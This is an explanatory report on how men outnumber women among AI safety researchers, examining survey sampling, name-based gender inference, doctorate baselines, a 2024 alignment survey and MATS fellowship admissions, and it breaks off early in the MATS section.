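# Gender imbalance among AI safety researchers

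## Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and how women's share is measured

Men heavily outnumber women in AI safety research, the work of preventing severe harm from advanced AI, but the ratio depends on whom one counts. A 2024 survey of researchers in alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, found about nine men for each woman. Among applicants to the summer 2026 round of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors, the ratio was just over two to one, based on counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026). Both figures can be right, because people working in a field and people trying to enter it are different groups. The figures also come from different kinds of data, which are prone to different errors.

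### The field and its people

Technical AI safety research includes testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, working out what goes on inside them (interpretability) and finding ways to supervise systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Governance research deals with safety standards, audits, liability law and international agreements. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists both kinds of work in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

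AI ethics is a neighbouring field with its own conferences and researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe safety researchers as concerned with robustness, alignment and existential risk, and ethics researchers as concerned with fairness, accountability and the present social effects of algorithms. They found that 83% of collaborations in their co-authorship network were within one field. A count of AI safety researchers therefore usually excludes someone who studies biased hiring software, along with that person's co-authors. Women's share can change depending on how a count separates the two fields and whether it includes governance.

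AI safety researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, in university groups, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, companies and nonprofits do a growing share of the work because they have more money than universities and can move faster.

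The field's social origins bear on its gender balance. Modern alignment research grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and much of the early discussion took place in the rationalist community around the website LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA), a mostly male movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, supplied many of the early staff and much of the money. EA still supplies much of the money. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with EA ties that also pays for most of Transformer's own work, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that these overlapping groups merged into one community, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. People who survey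 the field today tend to look for researchers on the same forums.

### Counting without a census

Nobody has taken a census of AI safety researchers, and the field has no licensing system or membership roll. Data on AI researchers in general is also limited. *Gender Diversity in AI Research* points to small, unrepresentative samples and the difficulty of getting diversity data from companies and universities.

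The number of people working in AI safety is very uncertain. In 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* put the number working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. 80,000 Hours has since cited a 2025 count of 1,100. It thinks that count may be too low, because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. Roytburg and Miller counted authors instead of staff and found 9,634 people whose papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 fell purely on the safety side. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper in the collection. The possible denominators for women's share therefore differ by a factor of more than twenty.

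In place of a census there are open surveys, programme records, staff lists and author lists.

An open survey, which anyone in the field may answer, lets people state their own gender, but its sample is self-selected because it includes only those who saw the invitation and chose to reply. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, recruited virtually all of their roughly 125 respondents through a post on LessWrong. AI Safety Support distributed an earlier survey as widely as its organisers could manage, yet one of them, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, estimated from the timing of the replies that half came from the audience of a single YouTuber, Rob Miles. If a channel's audience is more male than the field, the survey sample will be too. Collecting more replies through the same channel doesn't fix this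 bias, and a confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with an observed figure) doesn't reflect it, because the interval accounts only for random sampling error.

Programme records cover everyone who applied to a course or fellowship and separate applicants from those admitted, which a survey rarely does. But they describe only one programme's entrants. A new research track or better advertising can change who applies even when the field itself hasn't changed, and MATS says it cannot tell these causes apart in its own figures. About 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer 2026 round, but the gender table covers only 1,373 of them because it leaves out unfinished applications and people who gave no gender.

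Staff lists come closest to the ordinary meaning of "AI safety researcher", someone employed to do AI safety research. But a list built from organisations that call themselves safety organisations leaves out university professors who do the same work under another name, and may include events managers who do no research. Companies seldom publish who is on their safety teams. Whoever compiles the list must also usually guess gender from names, photographs or pronouns. Many organisations are so small that one appointment changes women's share considerably. In a team of ten, replacing one man with a woman raises it by ten percentage points.

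Author lists are much larger. A researcher gathers the relevant papers and runs the authors' first names through software that guesses gender. One source of error is the choice of papers. Roytburg and Miller, who did not study gender, sorted papers by keyword and then with a language model, and they left out preprints. A list built this way includes students who once co-wrote a paper on robustness but would never claim to work on AI safety. It also misses people closer to the centre of the field who publish mainly on LessWrong, where a good deal of alignment research first appears.

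Guessing gender from names also introduces error. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial services on the names of 11,999 marathon finishers with self-reported gender. Without nationality data, the services misclassified or failed to classify between 5% and 9% of the finishers. The rate was between 0.4% and 2.4% for Europeans and between 23% and 28% for Chinese nationals. An earlier study, *How accurate are gender detection tools in predicting the gender for Chinese names?* (Sebo, 2022), found rates of 53% to 90% on 20,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters. That test was harder than real use because it drew on a list of distinct names, common and rare alike, and entered unisex names twice, once as male and once as female. But even a rate of about a quarter is a serious problem for measuring women's share at machine learning conferences,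 where many authors have Chinese names.

Even a small error rate distorts the result when a group is mostly male. Sebo and colleagues found NamSor to be the most accurate of the three services. At the error rates they measured, on a list of 1,000 authors that included 100 women, NamSor would label 95 of the women correctly but also label 41 of the 900 men as women. The list would appear to contain 136 women, or nearly 14% instead of the true 10%. Gender API, another of the services, mislabelled 12% of women and only 5% of men, so it undercounted women in the marathon sample, which was half female by design. On the list of 1,000 authors, it would overcount them, at about 130, because there are nine times as many men to mislabel. It would undercount women only on lists where they make up more than about 28%.

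The software cannot classify some names. *Voices of Her* (2023), a study of gender among AI scholars, leaves these out of the denominator on the grounds that including them would understate women's share. This is reasonable if the unclassified scholars have about the same gender mix as the rest, but nobody can check that from the names alone.

### From ratios to shares

Some sources report men per woman and others a percentage, so comparing them takes a conversion. If there are *r* men for each woman, then every 1 + *r* people include one woman:

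women's share = 1 / (1 + *r*)

A ratio of nine men to one woman means that women are 10% of the group. Four to one gives 20%, and 2.6 to one gives 28%. If women's share is *s*, the ratio of men to women is *r* = (1 − *s*) / *s*.

The same change in the ratio of men to women can mean very different changes in women's share. A fall from 9:1 to 8:1 adds about one percentage point to the share, while a fall from 3:1 to 2:1 adds more than eight. Averaging ratios is also misleading. If two groups of equal size have ratios of 9:1 and 2.6:1, their combined ratio is about 4.3:1, well below the midpoint of 5.8:1.

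The formula assumes that everyone counted is a man or a woman. A ratio of men to women omits non-binary people, but a percentage may or may not count them in the denominator. The summer 2026 applicants in the MATS table were 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people, so women were 31.9% of the men and women combined and 31.3% of all applicants. If a fraction *n* of the group is neither male nor female, or did not state their gender, women's share of the whole group is (1 − *n*) / (1 + *r*). The gap between the two percentages grows with *n*, and in surveys where many people skip the gender question, it can be larger than a year or two of real change.

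Small numbers also make it hard to compare non-binary applicants with men. One of those 25 non-binary applicants passed the mentors' bar, or 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 19.5%. That range is compatible with a pass rate much lower than men's 8.3% or more than twice as high. Author lists don't help, because software that sorts first names into male and female cannot detect non-binary people. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* recommends asking people directly wherever possible, for accuracy as well as respect.

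### Where a gap can open

To become a senior AI safety researcher, a person has to take an interest in the subject, apply for a position, get it, stay, and win promotion. Men and women can get through any of these stages at different rates, and the effects multiply. If men outnumber women 2.6 to 1 among applicants and both have the same selection rate (the percentage of a group's applicants who get in), the ratio among those accepted is still 2.6. If men's selection rate is 1.5 times women's, the ratio rises to 3.9. For selection alone to raise the ratio from 2.6 to 9, men's selection rate would have to be about 3.5 times women's, a difference that would be plain in any decent set of programme records.

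People have offered five main explanations of the imbalance, and they point to different stages:

- Safety research recruits from mathematics and computing, where women are already scarce; Stanford HAI's *AI Index Diversity Report*, from 2021, put them below 19% of new AI and computer science PhDs in North America. On this account the gap exists before anyone applies, and the applicant pool should look much like those fields.
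- Organisations recruit through personal networks that are themselves mostly male. The gap should then appear in who hears of an opening and applies, and it should be widest where there was no public call.
- Women and men differ, on average, in what they want to work on. That would produce a gap at the stage of interest, and an uneven one, larger in some research topics than in others.
- Sexual harassment and an unwelcoming culture drive women out, an explanation that draws on first-person accounts such as *Why I spoke to Time magazine*, by a woman who works in AI research. Here the main loss should come after entry, among women who leave.
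- The people who choose among candidates favour men over equally good women. This should lower women's selection rate and slow their promotion.

The same cause can affect women's share at more than one stage. Harassment can reduce the number of women who apply as well as the number who stay, because women who hear bad things about a community may never apply to join it. Hiring through acquaintances also affects selection. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than assessing a stranger.

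Selection rates alone cannot show whether reviewers are biased. If the women who apply are stronger on average than the men, fair reviewers would accept them more often, so equal rates could reflect bias. Women may also be accepted less often without any bias, because they apply more often to tracks with fewer places. Similarly, a shortage of women in senior roles may be weak evidence about promotion today, since current leaders mostly entered the field years ago, from an applicant pool that may have been far more male than it is now.

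## Women's share of machine learning research as a whole

If AI safety research is mostly male because it recruits from machine learning, women should make up about the same share of both fields. Published figures for women's share of machine learning range from about 10% to just over 30%, mostly because sources count different groups. Women are 29% of the people who list AI engineering skills on LinkedIn, 17% of those who earn an AI doctorate in the United States, and 14% of the editors of leading AI journals.

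### New doctorates

The best data cover people who have just finished a doctorate. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys them every year and asks their sex, so it doesn't have to be guessed from names. In the 2024 results, published in *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex*, women earned 51 of the 295 doctorates in AI and 46 of the 220 in data mining and machine learning, or 18.8% of the two combined. Women earned 23.8% of doctorates in computer science, a much larger category that includes many people who study AI. The table also covers some other fields that could supply technical or governance researchers.

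| Field of US doctorate, 2024 | Doctorates | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 295 | 51 | 17.3% |
| Data mining and machine learning | 220 | 46 | 20.9% |
| Physics | 1,932 | 410 | 21.2% |
| Computer science | 1,772 | 422 | 23.8% |
| Mathematics | 921 | 249 | 27.0% |
| Philosophy | 438 | 160 | 36.5% |
| International relations and national security | 131 | 50 | 38.2% |
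| Political science and government | 674 | 282 | 41.8% |
| Law and legal studies | 97 | 42 | 43.3% |
| Public policy analysis, general | 112 | 57 | 50.9% |

The AI figure varies from year to year because the group is small. WIA Report's *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* (2024), which draws on the same survey, put it at 20.4% for 2023. The three-point drop in 2024 amounts to about nine women.

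The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found nearly the same share of women in computer science, using student gender as reported by university departments in the United States and Canada. Women earned 414 of the 1,757 computer science doctorates for which the departments knew the graduate's gender, or 23.6%. They were also 25.0% of everyone enrolled and 24.0% of new doctoral students. The two surveys cover many of the same universities, so their agreement is better evidence that the records are accurate than that the share is similar elsewhere. The Taulbee figures don't break down AI as a specialty by gender.

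In the Taulbee data, women made up 23.8% of applicants of known gender to doctoral programmes in computing and 26.4% of those accepted. The comparison is rough, since 141 departments reported acceptances and only 125 reported applications, but admissions don't seem to lower women's share. The gap already exists when people apply, which fits the view that the imbalance in safety research begins before people enter the field. Acceptance rates alone can't rule out bias by admissions committees, though.

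Women's share is much higher under a broader definition of an AI degree. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that women earned 31% of US PhDs in "AI software-related" subjects in 2024, nearly double the NCSES figure for AI that year. The chapter uses a White House list of AI-relevant majors that includes computer programming and computational and applied mathematics. Roughly 6,000 people earned PhDs in these subjects, about twenty times as many as NCSES counted in AI. Few universities use the official code for AI degrees, so the narrow category excludes many AI researchers who graduate under computer science. That is a reason to read the AI and computer science figures together.

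### Authors of AI papers

The largest recent count of people producing AI research is in the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It uses data from the company Zeki on people outside China who have published AI research, built models or contributed to data repositories. In 2025, women made up 27.7% of this group in the United States, 27.4% in the United Kingdom, 21.8% in Germany and 17.5% in Japan. Saudi Arabia had the highest share, at 32.3%.

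These figures probably overstate women's share of machine learning research in the narrow sense. The US count alone includes about 220,000 people, only 42% of whom hold a PhD. Healthcare and bioinformatics is one of the most common specialisms worldwide, and women earn more than half of US doctorates in the biological sciences. A biologist who applies an existing model to protein data can therefore count as an AI author alongside someone who designs new training methods. The chapter's discussion of gender also leaves out how Zeki determined people's gender. With a dataset this large, the company presumably relied at least partly on names.

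Counts of narrower groups tend to be lower. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) reports that women were first authors of 23.2% of 15,337 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate that women were about 29% of NLP authors. It also cites membership records from the field's main association, which show that 24% of members were women in 2017, with the gender of another 6% unknown. Women may make up a larger share of NLP than of machine learning generally, because NLP draws partly on linguistics, where women earned 54% of US doctorates in 2024.

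The lowest share of women among authors comes from Brazil. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers every paper at the country's main AI conference from 2015 to 2025. A language model inferred first authors' gender from their given names. Women were 13.9% of first authors, excluding the 4% the model couldn't classify. Zeki's figure for Brazil, which covers a much wider group of people, is 19.8%.

The most direct comparison for technical safety research would be with authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main general machine learning conferences. Good recent counts of women among them are hard to find, and many authors have Chinese names, which gender-guessing software handles badly. The doctorate figures are a better guide for now.

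### The AI workforce

LinkedIn has much more data than any conference, but on a more loosely defined group. According to *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), which the World Economic Forum wrote with LinkedIn, women were 29.4% of the LinkedIn members in 75 economies who listed an AI engineering skill. These skills include machine learning and large language models, but not the use of tools such as ChatGPT, which LinkedIn classifies as AI literacy.

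This count includes anyone who has added a relevant skill to their LinkedIn profile, so a marketing analyst who has taken a machine learning course counts the same as a research scientist at an AI company. Women who have these skills seem to leave them off their profiles more often than men do. When LinkedIn also included skills it inferred from the rest of a profile, women's share rose from 29.8% to 37.7%. The paper does not explain how LinkedIn determined members' gender.

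The World Economic Forum (2018) found in LinkedIn data that women with AI skills were more likely than men with those skills to use and apply AI in their jobs, and less likely to develop it. If that still holds, counting people with AI skills will overstate women's share of the people who build AI systems.

A 2026 LinkedIn study of roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries found that women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% of AI roles elsewhere (Carrier Management, 2026). The study defined an AI company as one where at least a tenth of all jobs are explicitly AI-related, according to The Persistent, a news outlet.

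In the study, women made up 18% of those with the title "member of technical staff", which several leading AI companies give to researchers and engineers, according to Fortune (2026). Press accounts differ over whether the figures for individual titles cover everyone in the job or only new hires. Either way, 18% is close to women's share of new doctorates in AI and machine learning, and well below 29%.

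### Whether the share is rising

Women's share of LinkedIn members listing AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum paper, the original source for these figures. The gap between women and men narrowed in 74 of the 75 economies over the last five years of the series.

But far more LinkedIn members list an AI skill than before. Among men the share grew from 0.3% in 2018 to 2.0% in 2025, and among women it grew from 0.1% to 1.1%, so most of the people in the later count weren't in the earlier one. As AI skills spread from specialists to technical workers in general, women's share of those listing them would probably move towards their share of the technical workforce, which was 28.2% in 2024 according to the same paper. That could happen without any change in who does AI research.

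Most measures of women's share of research have changed little. Using Zeki data, Stanford HAI found that the ratio of men to women among AI authors and inventors barely changed in almost every country between 2010 and 2025. The Computing Research Association found that women's share of computer science doctorates held steady from 2020 to 2025, even as the number of women graduating rose. Over a longer period, women's share of new AI PhDs rose by 3.2 points, from 2011 to 2021, when it reached 21.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023*. At that rate, women would earn half of new AI PhDs in about ninety years.

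In the Brazilian series, women's share of first authors was 13.0% in 2015, peaked at 21.8% in 2023, and fell to 10.6% in 2025. The conference is small, so changes between individual years can easily look like a trend. In the peak year, 19 first authors were women. When the years are pooled, the share changes little, from 13.3% for 2015 to 2019 to 14.3% for 2020 to 2025.

Researchers also still cite old figures, which makes the trend harder to see. *Bridging the Divide* (Vargas-Solar, 2025) puts women's share of AI professionals worldwide at 22%, a figure from a 2018 World Economic Forum report. The paper also describes the available data as fragmented and often dependent on proprietary methods, which fits both LinkedIn's and Zeki's data.

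Any rise in women's share of AI safety research in the past few years is unlikely to be due to a change in machine learning research as a whole. Wider recruitment and growth in the parts of safety research that draw on other fields are more likely causes.

### Seniority

In many areas of computing, a paper's first author did most of the work and its last author is the senior researcher who supervised it. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of how women's share changes with rank. In the NLP study, the gap was small, with women making up 23.2% of first authors and 21.7% of last authors. However, the study pools papers from 1979 to 2021, so the gap could have been larger in particular periods.

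The gap is wider among editors. *Still a Man's World?* looked at more than 4,400 editorial positions at 71 leading AI journals and found that women held 13.8% of them. The researchers see evidence of a glass ceiling, meaning invisible barriers that keep qualified women out of powerful positions. Such barriers may well exist, but editors are usually established researchers who trained years ago, so a count of them can't separate the effect of barriers from the effect of age. That would require comparing women and men who finished their doctorates in the same years.

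Women's share drops similarly at the top of companies. The Persistent reports that women held 13% of executive AI roles at AI companies in the 2026 LinkedIn study, about half their share of all AI roles there. In Fortune's figures, women were 26% of directors of AI and 20% of heads of AI, but 18% of members of technical staff, who are usually less senior than either. These figures don't fully fit Fortune's description of women's representation as shrinking at each layer. The titles probably don't form a single career ladder, because directors of AI work at all sorts of companies and some of them manage the use of AI more than its development.

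Women's share also falls between graduation and employment. According to the World Economic Forum paper, women were 35.5% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2017, but only 29.6% of people who entered jobs in these fields in 2018. This drop of about six percentage points is as large as the whole seven-year rise in LinkedIn's data on AI skills. The graduate and job figures cover much more than AI, but they mean that a baseline taken from degrees can overstate women's share of the workforce.

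### A sample of 97 researchers

These figures all come from large groups, and a small sample can look very different. In February and March 2022, an interviewer spoke to 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and the risks from advanced systems. Of these, 87 were men (90%), eight were women (8%) and two were in neither category. That is nearly eleven men for each woman, compared with nine in the 2024 alignment survey.

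The organisers selected 92 of the 97 interviewees from researchers with 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML and found the other five through recommendations. This wasn't a sample of safety researchers, and only two interviewees described their own work as long-term AI safety. More than half worked in the United States, and PhD students were the largest group by rank.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why there were so few women. If women made up 20% of the people who could have been sampled, a random draw of 95 men and women would include eight or fewer women only about 0.2% of the time. If they made up 15%, the chance would be about 4%. So either the researchers submitting to these two conferences included a considerably smaller share of women than new doctorate holders did, or women were less likely to be invited or to accept. The gender totals alone are not enough to determine which.

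The interviews weaken any argument that AI safety research is more male than machine learning if it rests only on a nine-to-one ratio of men to women in a small sample. The sample of machine learning researchers had an even higher ratio, although its organisers began their search with conference submissions rather than a mostly male web forum.

### Choosing a baseline

For technical safety researchers, the best baseline is women's share of new doctorates in AI, machine learning and computer science. Women earn 18.8% of new doctorates in AI and machine learning combined and 23.8% in computer science, or 4.3 and 3.2 men for each woman. A reasonable working figure is about four men for each woman. Including researchers from physics or mathematics would hardly change this ratio, since women's shares in those fields are 21% and 27%.

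The figure describes people starting out, so it is somewhat high for senior researchers who trained when women earned fewer AI doctorates. It may be a little low for those who enter safety research without a doctorate. Women earned 27% of US bachelor's degrees in AI software-related subjects in 2024, although the same broad category gives 31% for PhDs. The figure also covers only North America, while the field has many researchers in Britain and elsewhere.

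LinkedIn's 29.4% is the wrong comparison for this group because a technical team that was 20% women would appear to have about a third fewer women than expected, even if women made up the same share of the people qualified to join it.

The wider safety workforce needs a higher baseline because it includes governance researchers, many of whom trained in politics, law or public policy. Women earned 42.5% of the US doctorates in the last four fields of the table taken together. If a fraction *t* of safety researchers do technical work, and women's share would be 21% in technical work and 42.5% in governance, then

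expected women's share = 0.21*t* + 0.425(1 − *t*)

Without a census, nobody knows *t*, the share of researchers who are technical. If it is 70%, the expected share of women is 27%; if it is half, the expected share is 32%. LinkedIn's figures for women in AI roles, 27% at AI companies and 31% elsewhere, happen to fall in the same range. About 30%, or a little over two men for each woman, is therefore a sensible baseline for the wider workforce. A ratio of four men to one woman would be ordinary for a technical team, but in a group with many governance researchers it would mean that the shortage of women had some cause other than the make-up of machine learning.

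## The 2024 survey of alignment researchers

The nine-to-one ratio of men to women comes from a survey that AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research, ran in early 2024. The alignment sample included about 125 people, roughly a dozen of them women. The ratio is more than twice the four to one expected in a technical group based on new doctorates. Berg and colleagues published two versions of the results in May 2024. One covers only alignment, and the longer one, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, adds a companion survey of effective altruists.

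### Who answered

The survey was for technical alignment researchers, so it left out governance researchers. AE Studio posted an open invitation with a link to a Google Form and promised to donate $40 for each completed form to an AI safety organisation of the respondent's choice. It paused the donations for anyone answering after March 9. To be eligible, a respondent had to be an alignment researcher with current grant funding.

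The donation records give some idea of who took part. The company paid out $3,720 for the alignment survey, which, at $40 each, comes to 93 eligible responses, or about three-quarters of the sample. The rest had no grant or answered too late. Of the 93, 37 chose to donate to AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers that had said publicly that it needed money. One respondent, commenting on AE Studio's results, had heard of the survey through the camp's Slack channel, was "strongly motivated" by the $40, and wasn't sure they counted as an "alignment researcher". The company replied that only seven of the 124 participants had said they were involved with the camp. Still, some people clearly found the survey through channels other than LessWrong, where nearly all the recruiting took place.

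Another commenter, who had given up on the survey because it was long, expected the sample to be mostly junior people who put a low value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. It also listed employers that respondents were willing to name, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. About 22 people, or 18% of the sample, said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

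That answers part of the objection. But one respondent is enough to put an employer on the list, and an "organisation" could be as small as two people with a grant. Google DeepMind is missing from the list. Most of the sample was under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. The sample seems to have been a real cross-section of people who read LessWrong and work on alignment, leaning towards those early in their careers.

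Recruiting through a mostly male forum would tend to inflate the share of men in the survey. But if men make up a smaller share of newcomers than of long-time researchers, a junior sample would understate that share. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is hard to say which way the result is skewed.

### Where nine to one comes from

Berg and colleagues describe the sample as 84% male, with about nine men for every woman. The 84% is a share of the whole sample, including people who were neither male nor female or gave no gender, whom the ratio leaves out. Dividing 84 by nine gives about 9% women, which leaves about 7% for everyone else.

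The same sum works for the companion survey of about 250 people active in EA causes other than technical alignment.

| | Alignment survey | EA survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 125 | about 250 |
| Male, as reported | 84% | 60% |
| Men for each woman, as reported | almost 9 | about 2 |
| Women, implied | 9%, or about 12 people | 30%, or about 75 people |
| Others and undisclosed, implied | 7%, or about 8 people | 10%, or about 25 people |

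The best fit for the alignment survey's 124 participants is 104 men, 12 women and eight others, a ratio of 8.7 men to each woman. That agrees with the "almost 9 to 1" in the body of the longer version, which is rounded to nine in its summary. These counts are inferred from rounded figures, but the true number of women is unlikely to be far from 12, since 11 would give a ratio of 9.5 and 13 would give 8.0. The company has put the anonymised responses online with its *alignment survey dashboard*, so an exact count is possible.

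Women made up 12 of the 116 respondents counted as men or women, or 10.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 17%. That interval corresponds to a range from nearly sixteen men per woman to just under five. The eight respondents counted as neither add further uncertainty. If all eight were women who had skipped the question, there would be 5.2 men per woman.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between this sample and the four-to-one baseline. If women were 20% of the people who might have answered, a random sample of 116 people would include twelve or fewer women about 0.4% of the time. So either alignment had a higher proportion of men than machine learning did, or women in alignment were less likely than men to see the post and fill in the form.

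The EA survey had a ratio of about two to one, even though the same company ran it at the same time, with much the same questions and the same $40. So a long psychological questionnaire from a little-known company isn't enough to produce a nine-to-one sample. The difference must come from the people each survey was meant for or from where they heard about it, and we can't separate these two explanations by comparing the surveys.

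Recruiting by open invitation may also produce an unrepresentative sample. AE Studio's EA respondents rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. A researcher from Rethink Priorities, which has surveyed many more effective altruists, commented on AE Studio's write-up that people who work in EA put AI risk at or near the top in Rethink's data. AE Studio attributed the discrepancy to differences in sampling and question wording. The dispute is about opinions, but a sample that misrepresents a community's priorities could also misrepresent its gender balance.

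### Newcomers and longer-serving researchers

After the results came out, a commenter from MATS reported that recent applicants to the fellowship were much less male than the survey sample, and asked whether experienced respondents were more male than new ones. AE Studio replied that there were no major differences by experience. It wrote that for "greater than vs. less than 6 months of experience", "the ratio looks more like ~5 M:F". The figure was "~8 M:F" at a one-year cut-off, and "the others still look like ~9 M:F".

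This wording is ambiguous because each cut-off divides the sample into two groups, and the reply gives only one ratio per cut-off without identifying the group. The ratio of five to one could be for the newcomers or for everyone else.

The ratio of five men to one woman must be for people with less than six months' experience. About 75% of the sample, or 93 people, had more than a year's experience, so at least 93 had more than six months'. If that group had five men for each woman, it would include at least 14 women, even if all eight of the others were in it, but the whole sample had only about twelve women.

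The newer respondents can't have included many women. About 31 respondents had a year's experience or less. If the 8:1 ratio of men to women applies to that group, it included about three women. If the ratio applies to respondents with more than a year's experience, the newer group included only about two. Respondents with under six months' experience are a subset of the newer group, so "~5 M:F" probably means two or three women and 10 to 15 men.

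With three women among 18 newcomers, the 95% confidence interval for women's share would run from 6% to 39%. That is compatible with a ratio of nine men to one woman, as in the whole sample, and with a ratio below two to one. The figure points in the same direction as the MATS applications but adds almost no evidence to them. Even if the difference were solid, the field may have begun to recruit more women, or women may have been joining at the same rate for years and leaving sooner than men. A survey taken at a single time can't show which explanation is right.

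### What the women thought

AE Studio also compared women's and men's opinions about alignment itself, using statements that respondents rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Berg and colleagues report that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as basically a matter of controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them. Women were also more likely to think the field should be more multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think an alignment researcher needs a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar field.

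The summary of results describes these differences as "meaningfully different views on foundational questions" and cites them as a reason to recruit more women. The text gives test statistics for several comparisons between alignment researchers and effective altruists, but none for these three differences.

Twelve women are too few for the survey to detect any but large gender differences. On a five-point scale, where answers typically spread by about one point around the average, the difference between the averages of 12 women and 104 men has a margin of error of roughly two-thirds of a point either way. A "slight" difference is likely to be smaller than that. Percentages are also imprecise, since each woman counts for more than eight percentage points. On the multidisciplinary question, a little over 55% of all respondents agreed. If 57 of the 104 men agreed, at least 11 of the 12 women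 would have to agree for a standard test (Fisher's exact test, at the 5% level) to detect a higher rate of agreement among women, and even 10 of the 12 (83%) would not be enough.

The survey also asked many questions. Comparing men and women on twenty unrelated questions would typically produce about one "significant" difference by chance, and the write-up doesn't include the number of comparisons made before these three. Berg and colleagues do call the project exploratory and ask others to replicate it with a narrower scope, which is the right way to treat these results.

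Even if the differences are real, they could have little to do with gender, because the women may have differed from the men in other ways that affect opinions, such as experience or academic training. A commenter who used AE Studio's analysis tool found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. If newcomers were less likely to be men, as the company's breakdown may suggest, some of the gap between women and men could be a gap between new and established researchers. Similarly, a psychologist working on alignment is more likely than a computer scientist to think the field has room for psychologists, regardless of gender. Separating these effects would require comparing women and men with the same training and experience, and the sample has too few women for that.

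The answer about technical backgrounds could also result from selection. Women who believe that alignment requires a mathematics degree, and who don't have one, presumably never apply. Those who do join would then be unusually relaxed about credentials, even if women in general were no more relaxed than men. Because the survey reached only people who had already chosen alignment, and not those who chose other work, it gives only weak support to the idea that the imbalance comes from differences in what men and women want to work on.

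### Later surveys

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the gender ratio among alignment researchers again. The nearest comparison is with AI researchers in general. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of what researchers and the public believe about AI consciousness, reports the gender of 502 researchers: 428 men, 52 women, three who chose "other" and 19 who preferred not to say. That is 8.2 men for each woman. The study had more than four times as many women as AE Studio's survey, so its confidence interval is much narrower, from about 8% to 14% women.

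Like the 97 interviews from 2022, these figures weaken the case that a nine-to-one ratio of men to women shows alignment is unusually male. Women were 10.8% of the men and women in the consciousness survey and about 10.3% in AE Studio's, which is no meaningful difference at these sample sizes. Whatever kept women's share in the consciousness survey at about half their share of new doctorates could also have affected AE Studio's survey. Women's share of alignment researchers looks similar to their share of AI researchers in other surveys, but about half their share of new doctorates.

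Not all surveys of AI researchers find such a large imbalance. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) had more than 300 respondents, about 66% of them male and 25% female, or 2.6 men for every woman. Many came from neuroscience and computational linguistics, so a higher share of women is to be expected. Still, the ratio was less than a third of the one in the consciousness survey, which was published within about a month of it. Samples vary so much that a single survey with twelve women can't establish the ratio for a whole field.

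A better survey would sample from a list of alignment researchers instead of recruiting through a forum post, and it would need many more respondents. If women make up about 10% of the field, estimating their share to within three percentage points would require answers from roughly 300 to 400 randomly chosen researchers. That is a large part of a field that one 2025 count put at 1,100 people, and it is hard to get busy specialists to respond. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists in AI reliability and security about research priorities, got 53 responses despite extensive outreach. If 10% of researchers are women, a sample of that size would include about five.

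## Applicants, fellows and mentors in the MATS fellowship, 2023 to 2026

The admissions records of the MATS fellowship cover far more women than any survey of alignment researchers. They include the outcomes of 989 women and 2,376 men who applied in four rounds between winter 2024–25 and summer 2026. Of these applicants, 7.8% of the women and 8.2% of the men succeeded, a difference small enough to be chance. So MATS's selection process doesn't seem to reduce the share of women much. The larger gender differences are in who applies and, perhaps, between the fellows and the senior researchers who mentor them.

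### How MATS chooses its fellows

A MATS fellow spends about 12 weeks on a research project under an experienced researcher, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS (2026) reports that about three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and that roughly 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. By January 2026, MATS had supported more than 500 researchers. AI safety is a small field, so the program's admissions can affect its overall gender balance.

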